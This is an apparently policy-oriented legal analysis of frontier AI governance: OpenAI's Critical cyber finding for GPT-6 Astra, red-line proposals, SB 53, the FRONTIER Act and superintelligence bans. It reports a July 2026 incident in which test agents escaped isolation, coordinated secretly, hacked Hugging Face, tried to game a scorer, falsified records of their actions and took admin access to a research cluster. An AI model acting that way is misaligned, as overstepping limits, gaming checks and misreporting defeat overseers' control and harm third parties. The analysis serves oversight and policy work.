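Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did well on this test, during which it found and exploited two unreported flaws.

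OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took control of the browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

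Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

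A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have made a respectable case from these results. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had demonstrated full attacks on one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had found none against fully hardened targets. OpenAI deserves some credit for reaching the more cautious answer under its framework, which calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the label had triggered a long legal ban on sales, the company's lawyers would probably have spent August disputing whether the results met the definition.

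### Whether OpenAI had to stop

Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI's public account describes no complete stop. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new security requirements. It called the model Critical four days after the large training run resumed.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that the halt applies only until suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI built them in August: stronger isolation, encryption of the model's files, monitoring of everything the model did with tools, and alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it. Other parts of the framework support this reading, because they let OpenAI continue developing a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. On balance, the framework permitted safeguards instead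 of a halt.

It is less clear that OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard rather than just deciding that the safeguards it had built were good enough. In September it tested whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the same test the framework uses for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that these words could describe the safeguards needed at any level of danger.

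OpenAI had not made the promised update to its framework either, as far as its public documents show. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI assessed Astra under the April 2025 definitions and released it.

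OpenAI suspected the danger on 6 August and confirmed it on 1 September, and it used the weeks in between to prepare safeguards. That was sensible, but it meant OpenAI could say, by the time of the formal finding, that there was no longer a reason to halt.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but this may not cover OpenAI's promise to halt. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. That document describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A prosecutor would first have to show that the halt clause belonged to the framework that SB 53 makes binding, and then that "specified" required more than OpenAI's own satisfaction.

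### Red lines before Astra

Scientists and governments had been proposing limits of this kind for more than two years. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing with five red lines. Under these, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
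- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Astra would probably have crossed the fourth IDAIS line, which covers what a system is able to do, even if it usually refuses. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows a model with the same ability if the safeguards are good enough.

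Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to define the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Because each company set its own thresholds, it also decided when its promise to stop would apply.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and backed by more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations, asked states to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to the states, but gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that replicate themselves.

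The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew representatives from 170 countries. The next will take place in New York in 2027 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*), after the deadline in the Global Call. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any attempt at global control of AI. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026) describes several calls for oversight, but no agreed list of prohibitions.

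According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, Guterres thought there should be clear agreement that children should not be exposed to unregulated AI systems and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Both points concern what people do with AI, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do.

### Uses, behaviours and capability levels

People use "red line" to mean a forbidden use, a forbidden behaviour or a capability level, but a legislator would have to draft the rule for each one differently.

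| | Forbidden use | Forbidden behaviour | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A government lets an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | A model copies itself to outside computers without permission | A model can break into well-protected software unaided |
| Who would commit the offence | The person or body using the system | The developer or operator that failed to prevent it | The developer that went on training or released the model |
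| Main evidence | Orders, contracts and records of use | Computer logs | Test results |

Forbidden uses are the easiest to make an offence, because a person chooses to do something the law can describe. The EU AI Act already bans several, including some kinds of social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The main difficulty is enforcement, especially when the user is a government or an army.

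No person commits the forbidden behaviour in the usual sense, and a court cannot punish a model, so the law would have to hold a company responsible for what its system did. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 is a precedent. Under it, a company commits an offence when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law could make a developer guilty if its model copied itself to outside computers, unless the developer proved that it had adequate controls. Although the ban itself would be a rule, the defence would depend on a standard, so judges would still have to decide which controls were adequate. The law would also apply only after the model had escaped, though perhaps before it had hurt anyone.

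Rules based on capability levels can apply earliest, but they are the most awkward to turn into offences, because a developer often cannot tell before training whether a model will reach a given level. It would be harsh to punish a developer for an ability it did not expect, but if the law punished only known abilities, developers would have a reason not to test. The workable approach is probably to require developers to test for the ability and to stop when the tests find it. The same problem applies to outright bans on certain capabilities, which some later bills propose.

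### Whether a line fixed in advance holds

Advocates of red lines argue that a company should decide its stopping point before it has anything to lose. Once a model is nearly ready, managers can see the revenue they would give up and the rivals close behind them, and any ambiguous test result will look reassuring. A published red line is embarrassing to ignore. The Astra case gives this argument some support, since OpenAI disclosed its suspicion within a day, stopped work that was not secure enough, and accepted restrictions on a flagship product.

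Critics reply that the lines are vague or that companies move them, and both complaints apply to OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and noted that the Critical one sounded "extremely high". The first version of the framework also had a Critical level for persuasion. As quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, it covered a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on its message. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-level solutions. No model had reached the persuasion line, but its removal shows that a company can delete a line without anyone's permission.

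The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in *Path to Astra*, where it based the release on its safeguards.

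Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence for the critics. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections may set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

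That may well be true, but it supports the critics' point, since the pledge was supposed to hold under competition and Anthropic withdrew it because of competition. The same reasoning is an argument for legislation, because a law could stop every competitor in its jurisdiction at once. It would not stop a developer in another country, which is partly why the Global Call was addressed to the UN.

A company may also make its rules stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new reviews at each stage of development and "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular step. OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A fixed rule written in 2023 might not have covered the reasons for that decision. But OpenAI chose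 the standards and will decide when the model has met them, so outsiders have to trust its judgement both when it holds a model back and when it releases one.

### What a statute would have to add

The most important addition would be a decision-maker outside the company. In the Astra case, OpenAI decided both that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and the second decision was worth far more money. A statute that gave an agency only the first decision would change little. The agency would need access to the model and to test results that the developer would prefer to keep secret, including details of unrepaired flaws. It would also need to work quickly, since OpenAI published its finding only two days before release.

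Next, the law would have to specify what happens when a model reaches the threshold. "Halt further development" could mean stopping all training, stopping only the training that makes the model more capable, or keeping the model away from employees. A legislator should choose one, allow the safety tests and repairs that the halt is meant to provide time for, and say who can lift it. A clause might say that if a model takes control of a fully updated browser or operating system without human direction, its developer must stop capability training and release until the agency certifies the safeguards.

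A developer could follow this clause more easily than the words "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the clause is also narrower. It would miss a model that could break into cloud databases, as Astra did in Irregular's tests, unless the model also defeated a browser or an operating system. In a year or two, cheap models may also meet the clause's test, and the halt would then apply to much of the industry. The agency would need the power to change the test, and would have to publish its reasons, so that a developer could not change it alone just before a release.

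The clause would also have to specify how much evidence triggers the halt. If the clause required a formal finding, a developer could keep training for weeks while it investigated, as OpenAI did with the work that met its security rules. If the halt applied whenever the developer "cannot rule out" the capability, it could cover almost any strong model, because failed tests never prove that a model lacks an ability. One verified success on a listed task would be a clearer trigger.

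Finally, the penalty would have to exceed what the company gains by ignoring the line. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month, a two-month halt would cost it $1 billion in sales, a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation. A penalty tied to revenue from the model, or an order to withdraw it, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

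## The FRONTIER Act and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-6 Astra had become dangerous and when it was safe enough to release. The FRONTIER Act would give the government part of that decision by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents were behind an intrusion into Hugging Face. The bill's 74-page text is dated 22 July, one day after the disclosure, so its drafters can hardly have written it in response, and the intrusion is therefore a fair test of their definitions.

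### The intrusion

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves. It had reduced the usual safeguards and confined the agents to isolated computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

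OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but still went ahead. The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scorer was simpler than they believed.

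Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it informed law enforcement. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that nobody was physically injured and that the financial harm was limited.

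The largest sum attached to the incident was the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to contribute for cyber defence. He also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he had not sued, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July. Even if a court treated the whole $100 million as property damage, it would be a tenth of the amount in the catastrophic risk definition.

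OpenAI could have recognised the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July.

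### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four reporting triggers require death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth, deception, could apply to the intrusion. It does not require anyone to be hurt. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet parts of this trigger but doubted that it met all of them. Public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest part to show was that the incident had demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it was so far removed from mass injury or destruction.

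The August investigation strengthened the case that the agents had practiced deception. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents believed the scorer would read those records, and the scorer was one of the ways OpenAI checked their work. This weakens OpenAI's possible reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape their developer's control.

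SB 53 excludes evaluations only from its deception trigger, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena note, OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills.

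California's officials still concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. He did not publicly go through each trigger, and his statement does not show whether OpenAI filed a report voluntarily. No such report has become public, but one could exist, because Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for these reports and the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's Public Records Act. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

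Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. It probably had a better chance than SB 53 of covering it, because its reporting duty did not depend on injury. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the agents' behaviour "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, much as it could under SB 53.

Without a duty to report, outsiders depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The independent investigators had agreed to leave the company's own inquiry and its planned repairs out of their work. Even a mandatory report might not have added much. Arnold and Llerena found that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They recommend giving an agency the power to demand more details after an incident, such as how long the company took to notice it and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

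### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act adds duties as a company grows. Its financial tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
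| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" for continuing assessment |

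The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. If these were strict enough, a company could no longer comply by following a weak framework, as it can under SB 53.

The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, much as in Illinois. The verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would see unredacted records, question staff and examine the company's systems. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have a week to say whether it thought the response was adequate.

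But the bill does not itself require the company to carry out the recommendations. Its penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are for failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government. The Under Secretary must specify in regulations when corrective action becomes mandatory. The strength of the system depends largely on those regulations, which have not been written yet.

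The bill also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few verifiers would take the work, because none could pay for a large catastrophe. But with it, a verifier's main reason to be careful is the threat of losing its licence, and the company being assessed chooses the verifier. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

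### Would the intrusion have counted?

The FRONTIER Act takes its four incident categories from the state laws but removes the injury requirement for loss of control and for unauthorised access to a model's weights. The table assumes that OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the models involved. If it used fewer, none of these provisions would apply.

| Provision | What it requires | Was it met at Hugging Face? |
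|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, access to or theft of weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed; California said the incident was below the threshold |
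| FRONTIER Act, loss of control | No injury; no definition | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, access to or theft of weights | No injury | Not established |
| FRONTIER Act, harm from a catastrophic risk | Same harm as SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Uncertain |

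OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. They had left their isolated computers and were attacking another company, and OpenAI did not know for eight days after the break-in. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and Arnold and Llerena consider it arguable whether the phrase fits this incident. Some security researchers blamed OpenAI for setting up the test environment badly, according to The Next Web. Building on that criticism, a lawyer could argue that the agents were hacking, as OpenAI had told them to, in a place OpenAI had failed to close off. OpenAI could also point out that it was able to begin stopping the test once it noticed the activity.

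Defining "loss of control" could settle much of this. The definition might cover any case in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to detect and stop it within, say, an hour. The Hugging Face intrusion would easily qualify, but so would many trivial episodes, such as an agent editing the wrong file overnight, unless the definition also required the model to reach a system it had no permission to use. Without a definition, a cautious company might flood the Under Secretary with reports while a less cautious one sent none.

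The wording also affects when a report is due. The 72-hour reporting period would start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If unauthorised internet access counts as a loss of control, OpenAI arguably learned enough in late May, when one of its teams saw it happen. The company might reply that the people responsible for security did not yet understand what it meant. That reply might fail, because courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

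If the period had started on 31 May, the report would have been due on 3 June, more than five weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July would have come 48 days late, and because each day counts as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been $48 million. A timely report would have been more useful than the penalty, because the Under Secretary could have responded by ordering a special assessment before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

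The bill also changes the states' shared definition of catastrophic risk by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help make. It could therefore cover a hacker who closely directs a model, a case the state definitions may leave out.

### When benefits must outweigh a catastrophe

The verifier would have to judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, describes this standard as the benchmark for the verifier's assessment.

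The simplest way to apply the standard is to compare expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit in dollars, *p* the probability of a catastrophe, *N* the number of people it would kill and *v* the value assigned to each life, the risk is acceptable when

*B > p × N × v*

which means that the probability must satisfy

*p < B / (N × v)*

Suppose a model will bring $500 billion in benefits, and the verifier values each life at $10 million, a round figure close to the ones US agencies use to judge safety rules.

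| Deaths in the catastrophe | Value of the loss | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | Any, even certainty |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | Below 5% |
| 100 million | $1,000 trillion | Below 0.05% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | Below about 0.0006%, or 1 in 160,000 |

On these figures, a 4 per cent chance of killing a million people would be acceptable. So would a model certain to kill 10,000, although a verifier would be unlikely to approve it. The limit also applies to each model separately. If ten models each carried an independent 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent.

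A more basic flaw is that the standard compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. In Shavell's model of accidents, society is best off when a company adopts every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance of a million deaths from 4 per cent to 2 per cent would prevent 20,000 expected deaths, worth $200 billion at the same value per life. But the standard would not require it, because the AI model would already pass at 4 per cent. The standard therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more avoidable risk in place. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this through the minimum requirements for assessments, but a company could object that the regulation went beyond the definition in the statute.

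The bill also does not specify a baseline for measuring benefits. If rival models already do most of what a new model can do, releasing it might add only $20 billion in benefits, and the maximum permitted risk of a million deaths would fall from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The developer would prefer to count the whole $500 billion. The bill does not distinguish between people who receive the benefits and people who bear the risk.

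Nobody can measure either probability, a 5 per cent chance of a million deaths or a 0.0006 per cent chance of human extinction. Even if testers could simulate the whole event, they would need about 480,000 independent trials without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below 1 in 160,000. If one verifier put the chance of a million deaths at 1 per cent and another put it at 10 per cent, they would reach opposite conclusions on the figures above, and no available test could show which was right.

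The standard does have one advantage over the state laws, which is that someone outside the company must judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. A standard that allowed no risk would prohibit every capable model. Verifiers would probably inspect security, monitoring and test results, then describe their judgement in terms of costs and benefits. That might work tolerably well, but the statute should specify which safeguards matter, because a verifier could use the present definition to justify almost any conclusion about a popular product.

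### How the Secretary could stop a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the July attack. The order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only certain users and purposes, and it could allow work to continue with specified safeguards.

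The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must then issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings based on current facts.

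A developer could spend up to 45 days under a provisional order and another 90 under the first final order before the Secretary had to make new findings. The developer could challenge the power itself as unconstitutional at any time, but no court could review the evidence until the final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

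An order would also apply to later versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, to new models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. This would stop developers from using distillation to avoid the restrictions, as they can under rules based on compute thresholds. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so someone who had independently downloaded the model's weights could keep using them.

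A bigger problem is that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk is present as soon as it exists, even if the disaster itself is years away. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could therefore suspend a model that had a foreseeable and material chance of causing a disaster in ten years' time. A court would probably give "imminent" some of its usual meaning, but by the time it ruled, the developer might have been under an order for more than a month.

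It is also unclear whether the Secretary could have used the power in July. The actual harm was far too small, but Section 8 concerns future harm. The Secretary could have argued that agents able to take over many of Hugging Face's servers could do the same to a hospital network or a payment system. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were trying to get a passing score and had damaged very little. The Secretary would have had to forecast a much worse event from evidence about this one, and the text gives little guidance on how likely the worse event must be.

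The speed of the intrusion gives supporters of an emergency power a strong argument. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and had spread across several groups of its servers by the next day. An agency that first had to complete an ordinary rule-making or lawsuit would have acted weeks too late. A short order might also do little harm to a developer that could continue the work under better security.

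Critics can object that one political appointee would hold the power to halt a company's most valuable product. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would have the technical staff, but need not follow the advice. A formal technical assessment is required before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting one, so the Secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. An administration could use the power against a company that displeased it and face no review of its evidence for weeks.

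The greater danger may be that the Secretary fails to act. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even after a verifier reports an imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and halting a leading model would be costly and unpopular. The bill contains many safeguards against a hasty order and almost none against a failure to act, apart from the requirement that verifiers refer a risk of imminent catastrophe to the Secretary within 72 hours.

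### A judge and a kill switch

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. A judge does not answer to the President and has less reason to favour or punish a company. The government would also have to present its evidence before the halt, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it halt the model and defend the order at a hearing afterwards.

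Involving a judge need not take long, since federal courts can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The harder problem is that judges may lack the expertise to evaluate the evidence. A judge facing disputed test results and a warning that delay could kill thousands might simply accept what the department says, which would give the company little extra protection. Another judge might demand proof that nobody can yet provide. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

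Members of Congress also responded to the breach by proposing the AI Kill Switch Act. The proposal addresses whether a developer can stop its model when ordered to, which the FRONTIER Act mostly takes for granted. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down, which SB 1047 would have required. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. If they had used that access to block their operators, an order to stop them would have been hard to carry out.

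If Congress passed more than one of these bills, the emergency powers might conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to Section 8. This would protect developers from improvised orders under old statutes, but it could disable a separate kill-switch law that omitted the reference.

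### Replacing the state laws

Under Section 9, no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The word "new" sits oddly with that aim, because California could argue that SB 53's obligations predate the federal law. But the ban on enforcing such laws suggests that existing ones are covered too, and a court would probably have to decide.

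The case for a single national law is fairly strong. A frontier model goes on sale in every state at once, and three nearly identical frameworks add paperwork without adding much safety. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state reporting laws as too narrow, but they also think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that federal regulation was still the better way, though he was calling for a new institute to regulate reinforcement learning and not endorsing this bill.

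Opponents can reply that the states passed laws while Congress did not. A national law also removes the chance to learn from differences between states, such as Illinois's audits. A mistake in it would apply in every state, and states can often amend a narrow rule faster than Congress can. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach.

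The FRONTIER Act may leave states more room to regulate than either side expects. A duty to monitor models during training, which is part of what OpenAI proposed, does not obviously count as disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Neither does a ban like the one New York deleted, on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The bill might therefore remove the modest duties that states have enacted but leave them free to attempt the stricter ones that governors rejected. Companies would argue that such laws conflict with the federal scheme, but Rep. Trahan's office says the Act preempts state law only for the functions it takes on itself.

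Section 9 also expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so it could probably continue. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue for violations of the Act, although a federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would apply from enactment. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up a channel for developers to report incidents, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Section 9 displaced the state laws immediately, then for up to six months a company whose agents broke into another business might have no duty to report it to anyone, unless the incident threatened death or serious injury. Congress could fix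 this with one sentence keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones began.

### The bill in December 2026

Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by December 2026. A reported rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. The July text covers this only indirectly. Verifiers would assess catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including for AI research. But designing a successor model does not itself harm anyone, so a verifier worried about the pace of self-improvement would still have to connect it to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

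Auditors could avoid that difficulty by collecting facts about the research itself, such as how much of the work AI systems do, how often people check it and whether anyone can still stop a training run. They would need a common way to measure human involvement, since a company could call a project human-led when an employee had only approved the plan and read the results. Congress would also have to decide what should happen after a worrying audit. If the emergency power kept its July wording, the Secretary could not issue an order without evidence of a coming disaster, even if an audit showed that a company's models were doing nearly all of its research.

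## Two ways to draft a ban on superintelligence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could halt a model only after evidence of a coming disaster appeared. Other drafters want to prohibit the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them. They focus on superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at most or all mental work.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the systems it forbids by what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that would instead limit training compute and forbid some kinds of research.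 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it in 2025, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence.

### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

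The ban on precursors could take effect much sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because the phrases "deceive humans" and "modify its own functions", read literally, describe products already on sale. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and OpenAI's agents falsified records during the Hugging Face intrusion. Many coding agents can edit the files that store their own instructions. The bill's reach therefore depends on how narrowly its new regulator would read these phrases.

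A temporary pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, The Standard reports. So even a bill that bans by capability needs a compute threshold, and this one uses the same number as the EU. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. A developer would need an exception to retrain a released model, even to remove a dangerous flaw.

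The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Senate might prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, while a President who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules.

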